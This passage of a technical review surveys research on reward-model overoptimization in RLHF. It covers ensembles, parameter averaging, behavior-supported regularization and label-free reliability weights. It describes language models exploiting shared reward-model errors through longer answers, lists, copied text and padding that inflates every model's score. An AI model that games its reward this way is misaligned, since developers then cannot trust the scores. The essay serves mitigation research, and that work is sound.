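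Gleave and Irving suspected that the shared pretrained model made the ensemble members too similar, and suggested pretraining several smaller models separately. Based on their trend, thousands of members might also be enough, but running that many reward models on every response would be impractical.

### Overoptimization with a model in place of people

Seven months later, Gao and colleagues published the measurements of overoptimization described at the start, in which a large "gold" reward model stood in for people. Besides best-of-N selection, they trained language models by reinforcement learning against a single small reward model. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score followed

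$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

This curve peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-N selection to achieve the same improvement, so equal distances do not mean the two methods have optimized equally. Their results looked much more alike when plotted against the small reward model's score.

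Penalizing KL divergence worked like stopping early and did not improve the gold score at any given KL distance. Increasing the language model's size from 1.2 billion to 6 billion parameters barely changed the gap between the small reward model's score and the gold score, or the distance at which the gold score peaked.

Gao and colleagues think quality falls mainly because optimization pushes responses outside the reward model's training data. If longer answers are always better in that data, the reward model may learn that longer is always better, and optimization then produces answers so long that this is no longer true. A reliability estimate made on the starting model's answers would miss this error, because none of them is that long.

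Fresh human feedback should help. If developers train a new reward model after each of $k$ equal stages, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same, the formula predicts an extra gain of $\beta d\log k$. At the distance where a single stage has lost all its gain, four stages would have almost four times the single stage's peak gain. Gao and colleagues did not test this extrapolation, and they expect it to fail for large $k$. They also warn that their setup may not transfer to real preferences because reward models are substantially correlated with each other.

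### Cautious rules against the average

Coste and colleagues repeated the setup in 2023 with ensembles of five reward models. A 7-billion-parameter reward model served as the gold model, and the language model had 1.4 billion parameters. Most of the ensembles used 44-million-parameter reward models, which individually agreed with held-out labels 60 to 75% of the time. For best-of-N selection, they used up to 12,500 responses for each of 1,000 prompts.

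With clean labels, all three ensemble rules (the average, the worst-case score and the variance-penalized average) raised the final gold score by up to about 30% over the typical single model. With a quarter of the labels flipped, the gain was up to about 75%, but the average overoptimized while the other two rules did not. Those two rules also performed well in reinforcement learning, though they only reduced overoptimization there. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 stopped it without noticeably lowering the final gold score, whereas a single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which did noticeably lower the score.

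When the language model trained against the average of reward models with clean labels, the variance between their scores almost tripled. With noisy labels, the variance started much higher and grew about 2.5 times, compared with about 20% under the penalized rule. Training against the average had therefore moved the language model towards responses that some reward models overrated and others did not, so a measurement of disagreement from before training would have greatly understated the disagreement afterwards.

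These conditions favour an ensemble. The gold model supplied both the labels and the final evaluation, so mistakes shared by human raters could not count as errors. The flipped labels were chosen at random, so they did not introduce a consistent preference for something like length.

### Failures that every member shared

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used human preference labels and tested whether pretraining an ensemble's members separately helps. They pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each model five times on each task, giving 25 reward models per task and size. They could therefore build an ensemble of five either from one pretrained model, with members differing only in fine-tuning, or from five separately pretrained models.

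The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out data, with standard deviations between 0.3 and 1.2 percentage points. But for both summaries and conversation, two models with different pretraining disagreed on the best of 16 responses more than half the time. When reinforcement learning used one of the models as its reward, the average rank correlation between pairs of models fell as training went on, especially with a weak KL penalty. The correlation was lower for pairs with different pretraining.

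Ensembles whose members were pretrained separately did better than ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning. In best-of-N selection of summaries with the largest reward models, the chosen summary beat one from the starting language model 90% of the time with separate pretraining, 87.3% with differences only in fine-tuning, and 85.3% with a single reward model. The rule for combining scores mattered less. The average was usually the best rule or close to it, and the worst-case rule generally did worse, although Coste and colleagues had found it better than the average under label noise.

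Reinforcement learning still found errors that survived all this variety. Eisenstein and colleagues identified five changes that appeared when they trained against the ensemble as well as against its members:

- A conversational assistant wrote about half of its answers as lists. Only about 8% of responses in the preference data were lists.
- Reddit summaries doubled in length.
- Reddit summaries copied much more text from the original post.
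- News summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter.
- Those news summaries also left out numbers, which are easy to get wrong.

The reward models' shared preference for lists is the hardest error to trace to biased raters, because lists were equally common in preferred and rejected responses. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training moved the responses far from the region where the preference data separates good from bad, and that all the reward models extrapolated there in the same mistaken way. Average disagreement can therefore grow while the reward models still agree on the feature that the language model is exploiting.

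Optimization appeared to do less damage when the evaluator was a larger T5 reward model trained on the ensemble's preference data than when it was PaLM 2, a language model that was not trained on that data. An evaluator that shares the ensemble's training data also seems to share some of its errors.

### Averaging parameters instead of scores

In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned several reward models from one pretrained model, using different settings and data orders, then averaged their parameters to get a single reward model. This works only if the models share their pretraining, because averaging the parameters of unrelated networks usually produces a useless model. Scoring a response then takes no more compute than using one model, however many were averaged.

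Their theory explains how averaging parameters differs from averaging scores. It treats a reward model as a set of feature detectors followed by a weight for each feature, and lets $p_j$ be the probability that a training run learns feature $j$. Averaging the scores of many runs gives feature $j$ an influence proportional to $p_j$. Averaging parameters scales both the detector and its weight by $p_j$, so the influence becomes proportional to $p_j^2$. A feature that a quarter of the runs learn keeps a quarter of its influence when scores are averaged and a sixteenth when parameters are averaged. Parameter averaging should therefore suppress quirks such as memorized wrong labels, and when the team flipped a quarter of the labels, the merged model did memorize fewer of them.

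A feature that every run learns has $p_j=1$ and keeps its full influence under both methods. This is desirable if the feature indicates quality, but a bias toward lists would also keep its full influence if every run learned it. Parameter averaging therefore removes the errors that an ensemble already handles best and leaves the errors that all runs share.

The experiments used summaries labeled by a prompted language model. A language model trained with reinforcement learning against the merged reward model beat one trained against the best single reward model 79.4% of the time, according to the same kind of prompted judge that had supplied the labels. Merging more models delayed the collapse in quality but did not prevent it. Merging ten models delayed it longer than merging six but did not raise peak quality, perhaps because the last four were less accurate. Compute limits restricted Ramé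 and colleagues to ensembles of two when they compared merging with score averaging, but merging two models worked better than averaging their scores.

In a best-of-N test with clean labels, the second most accurate reward model chose better summaries than the most accurate one. Their accuracy ranking was based on 92,000 comparisons, so sampling error is an unlikely explanation. Reliability weights based on even perfect accuracy estimates may therefore be a poor guide to which model withstands optimization.

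### What work since 2025 has added

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct evidence that reliability estimates go out of date, in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*. They trained a model to predict which tokens (words or pieces of words) could come next in the reward model's training data. They counted a response as unsupported if it contained any token that this model ruled out. They collected responses throughout reinforcement learning, paired each with the starting model's response to the same prompt, and used a gold model to decide which was better.

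The reward model agreed with the gold model on 75.91% of the supported pairs, about the same as on its test set, but on only 58.10% of the unsupported ones. Unsupported responses became more common as training continued. If their share rose from 10% to 60%, for example, the reward model's agreement with the gold model would fall from 74% to 65% without any change to the reward model.

Out-of-date accuracy estimates especially distort the ensemble's confidence. Suppose three reward models err independently, each with the accuracy measured on supported pairs. When all three agree, Bayes' rule gives a 97% chance that they are right. On unsupported pairs, the chance would be 73%. If every model's accuracy fell equally, the relative weights would still be correct, so the ensemble would reach the same verdicts as it would with updated estimates, but with too much confidence.

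Dai and colleagues assign unsupported tokens the lowest possible value during training, which discourages the language model from using them. This should also keep any reliability estimate accurate for longer, because the language model's responses stay closer to the kind of text used to make the estimate. The language model can still exploit reward model errors on that kind of text.

Other researchers look for signs of exploitation inside a single reward model. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) compresses each response into a small internal representation and reports that exploitative responses consistently appear as outliers among these representations. This signal does not depend on agreement between reward models, so it could in principle flag a response that all of them overrate.

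Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, estimate a separate reliability for every response. Their training method compares each response's score with the average for a group of responses to the same prompt. If the difference $A_j$, called the advantage, is positive, training makes the response more likely, and if it is negative, less likely. Let $h_j$ be the reward model's internal representation of the response and $\bar h$ the group's average. The final layer computes the score as a weighted sum of the entries of $h_j$, so the smallest change to its weights that could reverse the sign of $A_j$ has size

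$$\Delta_j=\frac{|A_j|}{\lVert h_j-\bar h\rVert}$$

Training multiplies each advantage by $1-\epsilon/\Delta_j$, where $\epsilon$ sets the amount of caution. Suppose two responses each score one point above average, but their representations lie at distances of 2 and 10 from the group's average. Then $\Delta_j$ is 0.5 for the first response and 0.1 for the second, more unusual one. With $\epsilon=0.05$, the multipliers are 0.9 and 0.5, so the more unusual response has less effect on training.

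In most settings, the resulting language models had higher win rates under a gold model than those trained with a penalized ensemble or with Dai and colleagues' method. This method estimates reliability on each input without labels or a second reward model. However, it detects verdicts that a slightly different reward model would reverse, so it could miss a strong bias towards lists, which would produce large advantages that are hard to reverse.

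Two further papers help to interpret the older experiments. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares methods for estimating a reward model's uncertainty and finds that the model's size and initialization affect performance most. This is consistent with the suspicion that the choice of starting model matters more than the choice of formula. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) fits a new scaling law that also accounts for how much preference data the reward model had. With a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, the law explains 97 to 99% of the variation in the results. It predicts how far one can safely optimize against a single reward model, but not how to divide trust among several.

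### What label-free weights would probably have done

Weights inferred from agreement have one real advantage here. They require no new labels, so a developer could estimate them again after every batch of training. Suppose three reward models each compare pairs of responses with 80% accuracy and independent errors. The language model then learns to exploit one of them, whose accuracy falls to 60%. Its average product of votes with each of the others drops from 0.36 to 0.12, and the three-verifier formula gives

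$$a_1^2=\frac{0.12\times0.12}{0.36}=0.04$$

The edge is 0.2, which correctly corresponds to 60% accuracy. The new estimate catches the failure.

Now suppose the language model learns to add padding that raises the scores from all three reward models. Half the pairs contain one padded response, which all three models always rank higher and which is the better response half the time. The models perform as before on the other pairs. Each model's true accuracy falls from 80% to 65%, but the average product of two models' votes rises to $0.5\times0.36+0.5\times1=0.68$. The formula gives an edge of 0.82 and an accuracy of 91%. Updating the estimates makes them worse, because the reward models appear more reliable as the language model exploits their shared error more.

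A fourth model that ignores padding would get too little weight to change the result, like the model that ignored looks in the earlier decoy example. Under the worst-case rule, the fourth model's low score could still block a padded response.

The members of Coste and colleagues' ensembles differed only in their random seeds, so label-free weights would probably have been nearly equal. The result would then have been close to the plain average, which overoptimized when the labels were noisy. The cautious rules did better because they lower a response's score when the members disagree about it, which a fixed weight per model cannot do, however accurate the weight is.

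Eisenstein and colleagues' reward models left weighting just as little room to help. For their largest models on Reddit summaries, accuracy averaged 71.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. A model one standard deviation above the average would deserve a log-odds weight only about 9% larger than one the same distance below. If every member rewarded the move towards lists, no positive weights could have prevented it. In an ensemble with three members from one pretrained model and two from others, the formula would probably have favoured the three because they agreed more with each other, even though the benefit came from separate pretraining.

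Label-free weights look more promising for a varied ensemble such as Weaver's 33 verifiers, where the weights can remove clearly bad verifiers before training starts. How long that benefit would last is unknown.

### The missing experiment

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have trained a language model against an ensemble of reward models weighted by reliability estimates inferred only from the models' agreement with one another. The evidence for such weights comes from fixed collections of responses or from choosing among at most 100 responses to a prompt, whereas Coste and colleagues chose among up to 12,500.

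Several projects come close to testing this. The label-free version of Wu and Lu's router did train a language model, and roughly tied with a majority vote, but it learned from training feedback instead of agreement. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) scales down rewards based on a model's own guesses at the answers, using an estimated reliability for each guess, but it obtains some true labels during training to learn that estimate. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) takes its reward from one verifier of a different model family, so it has no ensemble to weight. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026) uses weights that depend on correlations between rewards, but those rewards measure different things, such as accuracy and length, so a low correlation doesn't show which one is mistaken. Researchers have also used crowdsourcing models in reinforcement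 learning to estimate how reliable human trainers are, as in *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

The nearest experiment with fitted weights is in *UMM-RM* (Fu and Xue, 2026), which trains a reward model whose layers contain eight parallel "experts", then merges the experts into one ordinary model by taking a weighted average of their parameters. One expert always gets 75% of the weight, and 1,000 labelled comparisons determine how the other seven share the rest. With a 1.1-billion-parameter base model, the better versions of the merged model generally reached higher gold scores during reinforcement learning than either ensembles of four separate models or Ramé and colleagues' method with three models, but their gold scores still declined after peaking.

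The weights themselves probably contributed little. Fu and Xue start the seven weights at equal values and adjust them for at most 200 steps with a learning rate of 0.0001. If they used the Adam optimizer, as in the rest of their training, each underlying parameter could move by only about 0.02, so no two weights could differ by more than about 4%. The gold model was trained on the same preference data as the reward models it was used to check, so errors they all share could go undetected.

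Part of the missing experiment would take little compute. Generating and scoring Coste and colleagues' 12.5 million responses took about 700 hours on A100 GPUs. Anyone with the saved scores could compare label-free weights with the average and the cautious rules without generating more responses. Testing the weights in reinforcement learning would require new training runs, preferably with separately pretrained reward models and an evaluator not trained on those models' preference data.
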